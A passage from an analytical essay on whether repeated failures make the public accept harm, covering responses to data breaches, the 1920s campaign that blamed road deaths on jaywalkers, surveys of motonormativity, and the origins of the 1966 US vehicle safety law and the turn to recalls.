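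The experiments are also more relevant to warnings than to failures. A warning reappears nearly unchanged within seconds or days, whereas data breaches involve different companies and information and may be months apart. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, note that attention recovers after a period without exposure, which should make it harder to get used to rare events. Studies of breaches themselves are needed to find out whether people grow tired of them.

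### Do people get tired of data breaches?

"Breach fatigue" is the idea that people react less to each new data breach because they have heard of so many. Rui Chen of Iowa State University and three colleagues looked for it in public reaction to the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed information about 21.5 million people. They collected more than 18,000 tweets with the hashtag #OPMHack over two months. According to the university's account, *Combating data breach fatigue* (2018), interest rose after events such as the resignation of the agency's director and then fell again. It fell by about 35 per cent after the first news but by 84 per cent near the end. Chen attributed the faster decline to acceptance or apathy.

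This is weak evidence of fatigue, because interest in most news stories fades as they age. Someone who has already complained about a breach has less to add when the director resigns. A better test would compare reactions in the first days of successive breaches. The emotions in the tweets are also hard to read as indifference. Anxiety gave way to anger and then sadness. Direct victims expressed more sadness than other people, but similar amounts of anxiety and anger.

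Browsing records show more clearly how few people respond to data breaches. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) examined the browsing histories of 303 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Only 16 per cent visited a page about any of six major incidents, including the breaches at the credit agency Equifax and at Yahoo. Of 59 people who very probably had an Equifax credit report, 15 read about that breach online.

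Many of the others may have heard of the incidents on television or from friends, and a follow-up survey suggested that the records covered only about 57 per cent of participants' browsing. Nearly three-quarters of those who did read about an incident took enough interest to visit more pages about it or about security in general, and they were more likely to do so when the stolen data were more sensitive.

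In a companion paper, *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) studied the passwords of 249 people from the same monitoring project. Sixty-three had accounts on one of nine websites that announced breaches in 2017 and 2018. Only 21 changed their password on the affected site after the announcement, eight of them within three months. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones. These 21 people had similar passwords on an average of 30 other accounts. Fourteen of them changed at least one of those passwords within a month, but they changed only four each on average.

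Both papers found a low response to breaches, but neither shows fatigue, which would require the response to have fallen over time. People may never have done much about breaches, even when breaches were rare. To show fatigue, researchers would need a measure of how people reacted before they had heard of so many breaches.

### What investors and customers did

Stock prices do provide a comparison over time. In *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024) studied breaches between 2013 and 2021 at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They used an event study, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return a statistical model predicts and attributes the difference to the announcement. They found that the market's reaction was significantly weaker than in studies from the previous decade,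 which they take as confirmation that consumers now see breaches differently.

Investors, however, estimate future profits. They may have noticed that earlier breaches did less lasting damage than they had feared. If so, the market would react less even if customers were as angry as ever. The comparison also depends on earlier studies, which may have covered different kinds of firms. For example, a breach that costs $50 million would take five per cent off the value of a company worth $1 billion but only 0.1 per cent off one worth $50 billion.

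Customers' spending bears more directly on the question. Dominik Molitor of Fordham University studied a breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. To remove seasonal swings, he used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change at the affected firm. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Molitor suggests that customers may pay limited attention to privacy. But a single breach can't show whether customers would have stayed away for longer in an earlier decade.

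The strongest objection to the idea of breach fatigue comes from people who advise companies on breaches. Security Magazine's *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue* cites a survey by Experian, a credit-reporting company, in which 72 per cent of Americans notified of a breach said they had updated their anti-virus software. One in five said they had stopped doing business with the company responsible. The article promotes credit monitoring and Experian's own advice on breaches, so its argument serves a commercial interest. Its figures are also self-reported, and people often overstate how careful they are. The password records differ sharply from these figures, though they measure another kind of response. The article is more convincing on the narrower point that companies should not treat customers' silence as forgiveness.

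### Other reasons for doing nothing

Resignation, as well as fatigue, may explain why people react little to breaches. For *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and followed up in 2017, 2020 and 2023, when 25 still took part. At first, participants thought apps requested their location or contacts because they needed them to work. They became more wary when targeted advertisements showed them that companies were tracking their behaviour, and some tried to confuse the tracking or keep separate accounts. Eventually they realised that companies could combine ordinary data about their lives to infer who they were and what they did, and they concluded that their own precautions made little difference.

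Meng and colleagues distinguish resignation from two similar attitudes: privacy fatigue, which is exhaustion from making too many decisions, and cynicism, which is distrust of the institutions that hold the data. In their study, exposure made people more aware of the problem and less hopeful about solving it, which is nearly the reverse of risk normalisation. However, the sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. They also studied routine data collection, and people may feel differently about data theft.

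People may also stay with a service because leaving is difficult. Sabherwal (2026), in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, compared Facebook users whose data had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with users whose data had not. Victims lost more trust and felt more violated when they found out, but within six months their attitudes were much like those of other users. Follow-up analyses suggested that victims kept using Facebook out of inertia and because switching was difficult. Their attitudes seem to have recovered because they stayed, not because Facebook had regained their confidence, perhaps because it is more comfortable to think well of a service that is hard to leave.

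The difficulty of switching is a better explanation for why people stayed on Facebook than for why the hotel company's revenue recovered in two months, because a traveller can usually book a room with another chain. Loyalty points and corporate contracts may have held some customers, and discounts may have attracted new ones. Many guests may also have seen no harm from the breach. Stolen data may never lead to fraud, and a victim of fraud often cannot tell which breach caused it.

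For some people, doing nothing after a breach may even be rational. Suppose someone has 30 accounts with similar passwords, and changing each takes five minutes. Changing them all would take two and a half hours, or $50 worth of time at $20 an hour. If the breach gives them a one per cent chance of losing $1,000, their expected loss is only $10, so leaving the passwords alone makes sense unless changing them would protect against several breaches at once. But if 150 million people face the same risk, the total expected loss is $1.5 billion. There is still a strong case for requiring the company to prevent the breach, even if it can be reasonable for each person to ignore it.

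### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict similar behaviour after a typical breach, but different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | People react less to each new breach of equal severity, and more again after a quiet period | Reactions of the same people to successive breaches |
| Resignation | Concern stays high, and people act when they get a remedy that works | Repeated surveys of concern and sense of control, combined with a trial of an effective remedy |
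| Switching costs | Customers leave when leaving becomes easy | Departures from similar services before and after a change that makes it easier to move |
| Little visible harm | People react more when they can trace a loss to the breach | Bank and fraud records linked to protective behaviour |
| Rational response to low loss | People act when the expected loss exceeds the cost of acting | Trials that vary the effort needed and give people accurate estimates of their risk |

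Existing studies only partly test whether repeated failures make people care less. The browsing study found more follow-up after more serious breaches, which fits a rational response but doesn't rule out fatigue with minor ones. Sabherwal's results favour switching costs over restored trust as an explanation. The students' concern about risky permissions shows that people can pay less attention and still care, though nobody offered them an easier way to stay safe.

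An experiment could use the notices that breach-notification laws already require. A company could send all its affected customers the same facts but give a random half a single button that resets their password and blocks new credit in their name. If many more people in that half acted, this would suggest that effort or a sense of helplessness had held people back. A survey beforehand could separate those two reasons by asking customers whether they thought their own precautions made any difference. Comparing customers who had received many earlier notices with those who had received few would help test for fatigue, if the groups were otherwise similar.

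Such an experiment should also measure support for regulation, because none of these breach studies directly measures whether people who do little to protect themselves also want weaker rules. Chen believes that "lawmakers will have no motivation" to strengthen the law if people do not care about breaches. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai, and Sabherwal, also found weak reactions, but they argue that regulation may have to punish careless companies if customers and investors don't. Both views could be right, since the conditions that make a rule more necessary may also reduce public demand for it. But people who have given up changing their passwords might still vote for a law that made companies protect them.

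## How did road deaths come to be seen as the price of driving?

Americans did not accept road deaths when cars first filled their cities. Crashes probably killed well over 210,000 people in the United States in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) reconstructs the public's reaction from newspapers, court cases and trade journals. Cities held "safety weeks", with posters of mothers holding limp children and parade floats that portrayed cars as demons. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets. In an interview quoted in *When did jaywalking become crime* (2012), Norton contrasted this with the present, when people treat such a death as "a private loss, to be grieved privately by the family".

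The law mostly favored pedestrians. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, and local limits were often lower. Most judges upheld people's right to walk in the road, and an Illinois judge struck down a city's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert explained in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt and made the car's owner pay. All this threatened the car's main selling point, its speed, since few people would pay for a fast machine they had to drive at the speed of a horse.

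### The vote in Cincinnati

Police could hardly enforce such low limits, so some people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop an engine from exceeding a set speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. The city's car interests paid for a large campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

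Many of the signatories cannot have voted for it. If all 42,000 had, a seven-to-one defeat would have needed 294,000 votes against, or 336,000 in total, in a city of fewer than 420,000 people including children. Some signatories were perhaps unable to vote or stayed at home. The campaign may have changed other people's minds, or they may have signed in anger and then thought about driving at 25 miles an hour. The idea survived for a while. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, although the top speeds they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

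The strict rule failed while road deaths still caused widespread anger, so it can't have failed because the public had grown used to the deaths. Either the industry won the vote through its spending, or people who hated the deaths disliked the rule even more.

### How the blame moved

Motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who by the mid-1920s called themselves "motordom", had usually supported the safety weeks until Cincinnati convinced them that they were losing an argument about what streets were for. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how they changed the terms of that argument. Where parents and pedestrians had asked who was guilty and who was innocent, motordom talked about freedom and a new "motor age" that had made the old customs obsolete. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had seen the need for this in 1920, when he warned colleagues that publicity over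 deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions".

Motorists shifted some of the blame for road deaths onto pedestrians, much as factory owners had done with workers. After new state laws made employers responsible for industrial accidents, safety posters began to feature Otto Nobetter, a fictional fool who maimed himself every week, to put some of the responsibility back on workers. The motorists' equivalent was the jaywalker. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. When New York's police commissioner applied the word in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

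Safety campaigns made the word "jaywalker" familiar. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco's campaigners pulled people into mock courtrooms in the street and lectured them in front of a crowd. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, gave offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. At a parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Some pedestrians resisted. One Michigan couple deliberately crossed everywhere except at the crosswalks and collected about 15 cards, and women in Kansas City used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the road.

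Los Angeles made jaywalking an enforceable offence. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to write an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians downtown to cross at crosswalks and obey signals. Similar rules had failed before, so the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station broadcast nightly talks about the new rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them, and made few arrests until after months of warnings. The club also promoted a bond issue for pedestrian tunnels near schools, which protected children and kept them out of the way of traffic. Cities across the country copied the ordinance.

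Manufacturers also tried to influence newspapers. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, sent editors blank forms for reporting crashes. It decided from the completed forms who was to blame and sent back statistics for publication. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had said before the first forms came in that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of the word in 1924, compared with 119 articles containing it in all the years up to 1922.

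By 1930, most people agreed that streets were mainly for cars, although driving continued to kill people. Even those who still jaywalked would have accepted that word for it. People had come to look for the remedy for road deaths in school safety lessons, penalties for reckless drivers, control of pedestrians and "foolproof" highways. Congress did not pass a law on the safety of the car itself until 1966. The 51,559 deaths in 1967 were more than twice the annual average for the 1920s, though there was far more traffic by then.

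### How much of this was the industry's doing?

Other historians give the public a larger role. John Rae wrote of Americans' "love affair" with the car, and Scott Bottles concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public chose to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Both published in the 1980s, so they were not responding to Norton, but they offer a serious rival explanation. People who wanted to drive had a reason to change their minds about streets, with or without a campaign.

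Some of Norton's evidence supports them. E. B. Lefferts, who led the automobile club's campaign in Los Angeles, admitted that pedestrian control was not particularly hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. The Los Angeles Times took the motorist's side, but Norton accepts that the paper may have reflected its readers' sympathies and that nobody can prove its advertisers were responsible. Police officers and safety reformers also spread the word "jaywalker", in some cities before motordom did. Even Cobb, who suspected that the industry was behind the new fashion for blaming pedestrians, wrote that he was not sure.

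Public demand doesn't fully explain these changes either, because most city families still did not own a car when they happened. The new rules took space from the majority who walked and gave it to the minority who drove. Clay McShane, another historian, attributes the rebuilding of cities mainly to an alliance between car interests and planners, and only in small part to mass demand. Car sales are also ambiguous evidence of what people wanted, for the same reason that undermined Starr's method. Someone may buy a car because the street has become too dangerous to walk in, and that purchase is a result of the change rather than evidence that the buyer wanted it.

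Motordom most likely pushed hard in a direction many people were already willing to go. Nobody can date the change in attitudes exactly, because there were no opinion polls, and people who write to newspapers tend to have stronger views than their neighbours. But it is fairly clear that the speed governor rule failed in 1923, before most of the effort to shift the blame. In this case, acceptance seems to have followed the defeat of a strict rule and then made it harder to propose another.

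The history of the car is a poor example of normalisation of deviance, although *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023) describes it as one. Americans fought openly over what the standard should be, and one side won, whereas NASA drifted away from a standard it had already agreed.

### Do people judge driving by a different standard?

To test for motonormativity, Walker and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 2,157 UK adults in October 2016. A randomly chosen group of 1,053 rated five statements about driving. The other 1,104 rated the same statements with a word or two changed to make them about something else.

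Of those asked about smoking, 75 per cent agreed that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 per cent agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. In the pair about danger, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think*, 61 per cent agreed that risk is a natural part of driving and that drivers have to accept the possibility of serious injury, while 31 per cent said the same about working. In a third pair, about theft, Swansea University, where Walker works, reports that 87 per cent wanted the police to act if someone's car disappeared from the street, but only 37 per cent if it was someone's "belongings".

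In *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, Goddard (2024) repeated the experiment with 403 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each version.

| Statement | Driving version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| If a thief takes a car (or belongings) left in the street, it is the owner's fault and police needn't act | 1.9 | 36.4 |
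| A delivery driver (or chef) may bend a few rules for the sake of the business | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Risk is a natural part of driving (or working) | 74.7 | 34.3 |
| There is no point expecting people to drive (or drink) less, so society must accept the consequences | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| People shouldn't drive (or smoke) where others have to breathe the fumes | 19.6 | 93.6 |

Three-quarters of the American participants thought that drivers must accept the danger to themselves, but only about a quarter thought that society must accept the harm that driving causes, and 55 per cent disagreed. Many people apparently regard injury as a risk that drivers take on, without thinking that everyone should put up with the results. That view falls well short of seeing road deaths in general as an acceptable consequence of driving.

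### Are the paired statements really alike?

The gaps are evidence of a double standard only if the two halves of each pair are otherwise equal, as Marco te Brömmelstroet, a researcher who later worked with Walker, acknowledges in Streetsblog USA's *Where Does 'Motonormativity' Come From*. Often they aren't equal because, as the activist Doug Gordon put it, "no one drives a cigarette to the grocery store". A smoker can usually walk a few yards and smoke somewhere else, while a driver may have no other way of getting to work. The people who breathe the exhaust also buy food that came by road.

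Walker answers that many car trips do nothing for society at large, and that with better planning nobody would need a car to reach a grocery store. This is a good argument for better planning, but Walker concedes much of the objection by making it. People in a town with no bus and no shop within walking distance may have sensible reasons to tolerate exhaust fumes, even if the town was built that way because of prejudice in favour of cars.

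The other pairs have similar problems. "Working" includes sitting in an office, whereas all driving involves moving at speed, so someone who calls risk more natural in driving may be stating a fact. Many owners have nowhere to leave a car except the street, and they lock it, but few people leave a suitcase on the pavement overnight. The chef and the delivery driver are the closest match, since both break safety rules for the good of a business. Theirs was also the only pair in which British answers did not differ, and the American difference disappeared when Goddard left out the neutral answers. The close match could explain this result, but so could Walker and colleagues' suggestion that people excuse ordinary drivers like themselves and their friends but not professionals. The researchers also say they chose questions with a good chance of showing a difference, so the gaps are not typical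 of people's judgements about cars.

Their best evidence of a shared prejudice is that people who didn't drive mostly answered like those who did, which simple self-interest wouldn't predict. The question about fumes was an exception. Among non-drivers, 31.4 per cent thought people shouldn't drive where others have to breathe the exhaust, compared with 18.0 per cent of drivers. (These figures imply an overall average of about 22 per cent instead of 17, perhaps because they leave out undecided answers.) Even so, non-drivers were far more tolerant of exhaust than the public was of smoke, and they too depend on deliveries, lifts and ambulances.

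Sliacan and Cibik (2025), in *Systemic motonormativity*, make a more basic objection. Calling an answer biased requires knowing what an unbiased answer would be, and they find it implausible that morality supplies one. They still think motonormativity is an important concept, but would apply it to a transport system that ranks drivers above everyone else, as well as to individuals' beliefs.

Researchers could learn more by varying the benefit of the trip and the alternatives to driving. They could ask people about exhaust from an ambulance, a delivery van and a teenager driving for fun, on a street with a good bus service and on one without. If people were more tolerant of exhaust from more useful trips, their tolerance would look like a considered trade-off. A double standard would be much harder to deny if they forgave the teenager as readily as the van driver.

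### Three countries compared

Comparing countries provides a rough version of this test. In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) surveyed 2,035 people in the UK, the US and the Netherlands. Each person rated both items in each of five pairs on a seven-point scale. Only the pair about fumes came from the original survey. The researchers combined the answers into one score, measured in standard deviations, with higher scores meaning more favourable treatment of driving. The average was −0.07 in the Netherlands, 0.34 in the UK and 0.36 in the US, with no significant difference between the last two.

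The Netherlands has better cycle routes than the other two countries and had large protests over road deaths in the 1970s, so its lower score could reflect either practical alternatives or a different culture. People in rural areas scored higher than people in city centres, as one would expect if a lack of alternatives matters. But people's ratings of how easy their streets made it to travel with or without a car had almost no relationship to their scores, after controlling for country and other factors. That points towards culture, although the ratings are subjective.

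The combined score is also a weak measure. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a group of questions measures one thing, was 0.28, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Two of the five pairs went against the theory. Participants were more willing to tax non-cyclists to help cyclists than to tax non-drivers to help drivers. They were also slightly less inclined to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale.

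The result on deaths counts against the view that the public sees road deaths as inevitable, but it also illustrates Sliacan and Cibik's objection. Every crash is preventable in principle, while everyone has to die of something, so an impartial person might give answers much further apart than 0.43 points. Without knowing how far apart those answers would be, we can't say whether these participants were too fatalistic about traffic.

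The study suggests another reason why a public that wants change might appear content. Among the Americans, 66 per cent thought they supported travel without a car more strongly than other people in their area did, and 8 per cent thought they supported it less. Walker and te Brömmelstroet interpret this as pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe they are in the minority and so keep quiet. However, participants may have exaggerated their support for a worthy cause. They also came from a paid online panel that did not represent each country's population, so their neighbours may really have been less keen.

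### How reporters describe a crash

Graham's plan in the 1920s assumed that newspapers could change whom people blamed. Kelcie Ralph of Rutgers University and three colleagues, including Goddard, have tested that assumption. They first reviewed 200 news articles about crashes, half involving pedestrians and half involving cyclists. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, explains that reporters often wrote "a pedestrian was hit", which focuses on the victim and leaves the driver out. Reporters also wrote "accident" instead of "crash" and usually described each crash as an isolated event.

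The team then had people read a story about a crash and say who was responsible. Readers of the standard kind of report tended to blame the pedestrian. Readers of a slightly edited version, which said "crash" and made the driver the focus of its sentences, were much less likely to do so. A third group, whose story included crash statistics and a description of the road, shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and was more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design.

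The edited version is the better test of wording because the story with statistics also gave readers new facts, which may have changed their minds. In both cases, the researchers recorded opinions about a single story, and readers may soon return to their old opinions once they see ordinary news coverage again.

In Rutgers University's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), Goddard says that the way reporters write about crashes influences the lack of widespread public pressure for safer roads. The experiment makes this plausible, but reporters may also give a crash only three sentences because their readers already find crashes ordinary. The most useful finding for regulation is that some people who would otherwise have blamed the pedestrian supported lower speed limits after reading how often such crashes happen and what the road was like. Their earlier tolerance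 may have come more from not knowing these things than from approving of them.

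## Why did the United States begin to regulate car design in 1966, and why did it turn to recalls?

For most of the car's history, American road safety policy rested on the "three Es": engineering better roads, enforcing traffic laws and educating drivers. Deaths per mile fell by 80 per cent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s under this policy, according to Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021), which is sceptical of the regulation that followed. But Americans also drove far more, so 34,000 to 39,000 people still died on the roads each year in the 1950s. Most people blamed the driver, as motordom had encouraged them to. In a 1957 Gallup poll cited by the Marist Poll, 47 per cent said speeding caused most crashes, 26 per cent named drunk driving and 25 per cent carelessness.

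### The second collision

In the 1940s and 1950s, a few researchers began to describe a crash as two collisions. First the car hits another vehicle or a tree, and a moment later the people inside hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the road. The second collision causes most of the injuries, and the car's design affects how bad it is, no matter who caused the first.

When someone travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) stops, their average deceleration is the square of their initial speed divided by twice the stopping distance.

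Stopping in 5 centimetres: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.05) ≈ 1,800 m/s², or about 183 times gravity

Stopping in 50 centimetres: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 180 m/s², or about 18 times gravity

In a crash, a rigid steering column stops the driver's chest over a very short distance. A column that collapses, or a belt that holds the driver while the front of the car crumples, lengthens that distance and reduces the force on the driver.

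Hugh De Haven worked this out after he survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War and wondered why other people died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Researchers at Cornell, UCLA and an air force base in New Mexico then confirmed that a properly protected human body could survive most of the impacts that were killing motorists.

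William Haddon, a physician with the New York State health department, became the first head of the federal road safety agency. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written in the late 1960s, he answered people who thought crashes were too rare to design for. He and James Goddard had estimated in 1961 that at least one car in five would injure an occupant before it was scrapped, and about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. Haddon pointed out that society had worked hard to remove hazards like polio, even though fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the virus had developed the disease. He thought Americans had treated crashes as "a medieval plague beyond our power of influence". That attitude is close to resignation, but Haddon offered no evidence of what the public felt.

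Doctors took up the idea in the mid-1950s because they saw the results of the second collision in their emergency rooms. They asked carmakers for padded dashboards, stronger door latches and collapsible steering columns. In 1956 Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, argued in the Harvard Law Review that manufacturers who ignored such advice were negligent and that injured people should sue them. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had learned of the research while working for the governor of New York, published "Epidemic on the Highways" in April 1959. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had telephoned Katz after reading his article, published "The Safe Car You Can't Buy" the same month. Nader became by far the most famous of them, but others had spent nearly two decades developing the idea he popularised.

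### From an empty room to a unanimous vote

Moynihan joined the Labor Department under President Kennedy, and in 1964 he hired Nader at $50 a day to write a report on federal road safety policy. The report was 234 pages long, and possibly nobody read it. That December, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut came across a newspaper article about the second collision. He later said it was the first time he had heard of the car as a factor in accidents. He asked an aide, Jerome Sonosky, to arrange hearings, and Sonosky recruited Nader as an unpaid adviser.

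The hearings opened on 22 March 1965 to a nearly empty room. Most of the senators on the panel stayed away, and so did the press. Officials from two federal departments testified that the government did not need to do more about car safety, though Moynihan disagreed. The room did not fill until July, when the chairman and the president of General Motors (GM) came to testify.

By then Congress had already begun to influence car design more quietly, by authorising the agency that buys the government's cars to require padded dashboards, stronger windshields and other safety equipment. After some complaints, the manufacturers put nearly everything on the doctors' list into all their cars.

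Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The book attacked the whole road safety establishment, but its best-known target was GM's Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear end, Nader wrote, tended to break away in a turn. (Federal tests in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars.) The book sold steadily at first, but not spectacularly, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the Federal Highway Administration.

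GM made Nader's book a bestseller by investigating him. Shortly before the book was published, the company hired a lawyer, who engaged a private detective to look for something that would discredit Nader. Investigators asked his friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether his Lebanese parentage made him anti-Semitic. Two men followed him into a Senate office building the day after he testified to Ribicoff's committee in February 1966. When Sonosky heard about this, he told Ribicoff he thought it had ensured that a strong auto safety bill would pass.

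On 2 March President Johnson sent Congress a much weaker bill that would have allowed but not required the government to set safety standards. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported that the administration expected Congress to balk, but congressmen complained that the bill did too little. A week after Johnson's message, GM admitted to the investigation. On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a nationally televised hearing.

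The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress explains that a Senate committee then strengthened the bill by replacing the optional standards with compulsory ones and requiring the first of them by 31 January 1967. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to none, and nobody in the House opposed it. Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. The Act relied mainly on design standards, which a product must meet before anyone can sell it. It also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects in cars already sold, and this requirement became the basis for recalls.

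The car industry had defeated Cincinnati's speed governors in 1923, but it had little presence in Washington and lost the fight over regulation in 1966. Manufacturers asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could develop safety features together. Joseph Califano, Johnson's aide, told the LBJ Library (1989) that the White House had the Justice Department oppose this. Henry Ford II complained about an early draft of the bill, and the White House expected him to be much happier with the later one, according to a memo published by the Eno Center for Transportation (2016). His complaint may partly explain why Johnson's bill was so mild.

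### Did the public ask for the law?

Most of the evidence from before 1966 suggests that car buyers cared little about safety. In Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, published in April 1966, a Ford vice president summed up the industry's view: "Styling sells cars and safety does not." Manufacturers liked to cite the 1956 Ford, which sold badly even though the company had advertised its safety features. Time also reported that only 30 per cent of cars had seat belts, and that only 36 per cent of the drivers who had them always wore them. If those figures are right, about one car in nine had a driver who always wore a belt.

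The industry's view was too pessimistic, however. About one buyer in seven ordered seat belts in the 1956 Ford, well above what the company expected. *Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992) notes that the death rate, after falling for years, rose from 5.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1965, and that some observers credit this rise with starting modern regulation. Few drivers would have noticed the change, but officials and safety campaigners could see it in the statistics.

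By the spring of 1966, the public was interested in car safety. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* called it an "urgent and popular issue", but added "particularly in Washington". Ribicoff had begun his hearings a year earlier, in front of almost nobody. This order of events suggests that a small group of researchers, officials and senators put the subject before Congress while most people still blamed drivers, and that GM's behaviour then drew the public's attention. That attention probably helped turn a weak bill into a strong one.

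This history fits poorly with the hypothesis that acceptance weakens regulation. Americans were about as tolerant of dangerous car design in 1964 as they had ever been, yet Congress passed a strict law two years later. The history fits better with the idea that demand for rules depends on having a known remedy, since nearly everyone who pressed for the law had first learned that safer interiors were possible. But the doctors' list was about ten years old when Congress acted, so a remedy alone was not enough.

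### How much did the law reduce deaths?

The death rate per mile on American roads fell by about four-fifths between 1967 and 2025. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). That estimate appears to credit regulation with the entire fall in the death rate. But the rate had been falling long before 1966. It fell by about 3.7 per cent a year between 1947 and 1961, based on the figures in Tedlow and Hundt, and by about 2.7 per cent a year between 1967 and 2025.

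To get a better estimate, NHTSA tried to separate the effect of safer cars from everything else that changed for people inside cars and light trucks. Their death rate fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. NHTSA estimated that without any of the safety technologies introduced since 1960, it would still have fallen to 1.96, because of better roads, less drunk driving, better trauma care and changes in who drives and where. Mashaw and Harfst conclude from these results in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that nearly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened without the safety technologies.

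This way of counting makes the technologies look less important than they were, because it applies them last and so gives them a smaller share of the decline. Other causes cut the rate by 57 per cent, from 4.57 to 1.96, and the technologies then cut what was left by 58 per cent, to 0.82. Without the technologies, about 2.4 times as many occupants would have died in 2012.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the law. Mashaw and Harfst point out that manufacturers had introduced all 18 life-saving technologies in NHTSA's earlier study before a standard required them, and that 14 were each already in at least half of new cars when its standard took effect. But nine of those 14 were covered by the first set of standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing ones. Carmakers also made some of the voluntary changes in response to the threat of regulation. Time reported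 in 1966 that they were rushing to add safety devices partly because they feared governments would impose strict standards.

Seat belts account for more than half of the 613,501 lives that NHTSA estimates vehicle safety technologies saved between 1960 and 2012. Belts protect only people who wear them, so much of this benefit depended on state laws requiring their use.

Economists have also argued about whether safer cars encourage worse driving. Sam Peltzman suggested that people who feel better protected take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit. Robert Crandall and colleagues rejected this in a 1986 book, quoted by Tedlow and Hundt, and estimated that deaths would have been about 40 per cent higher without the safety features adopted since federal regulation began. All this suggests that safer cars prevented a great many deaths, and that the early standards brought some of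 those improvements sooner and to more buyers than the market would have, though nobody has shown how much sooner.

### Why the agency stopped writing ambitious rules

Congress had expected the agency to force manufacturers to develop technologies they would not otherwise have pursued. The agency tried to do this until 1974, but by the mid-1980s it had largely given up and spent much of its effort on recalls, in which manufacturers repair defects found in products they have already sold. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst (1990) attribute this change to the legal environment and reject the view that industry pressure or a new idea of the public interest caused it.

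Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. The most damaging loss concerned passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people automatically. In 1972 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's first rule on them because its test procedure was not objective enough. In other cases, judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. The agency could rarely supply it, because it was trying to require technologies that manufacturers had not yet put on the road, and the 1966 Act let companies sue before anyone had to comply.

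Judges treated recalls differently. To win a recall case, the agency only had to show that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been hurt. Even a part that broke because owners overloaded their cars could count as defective, if the manufacturer could have foreseen the overloading.

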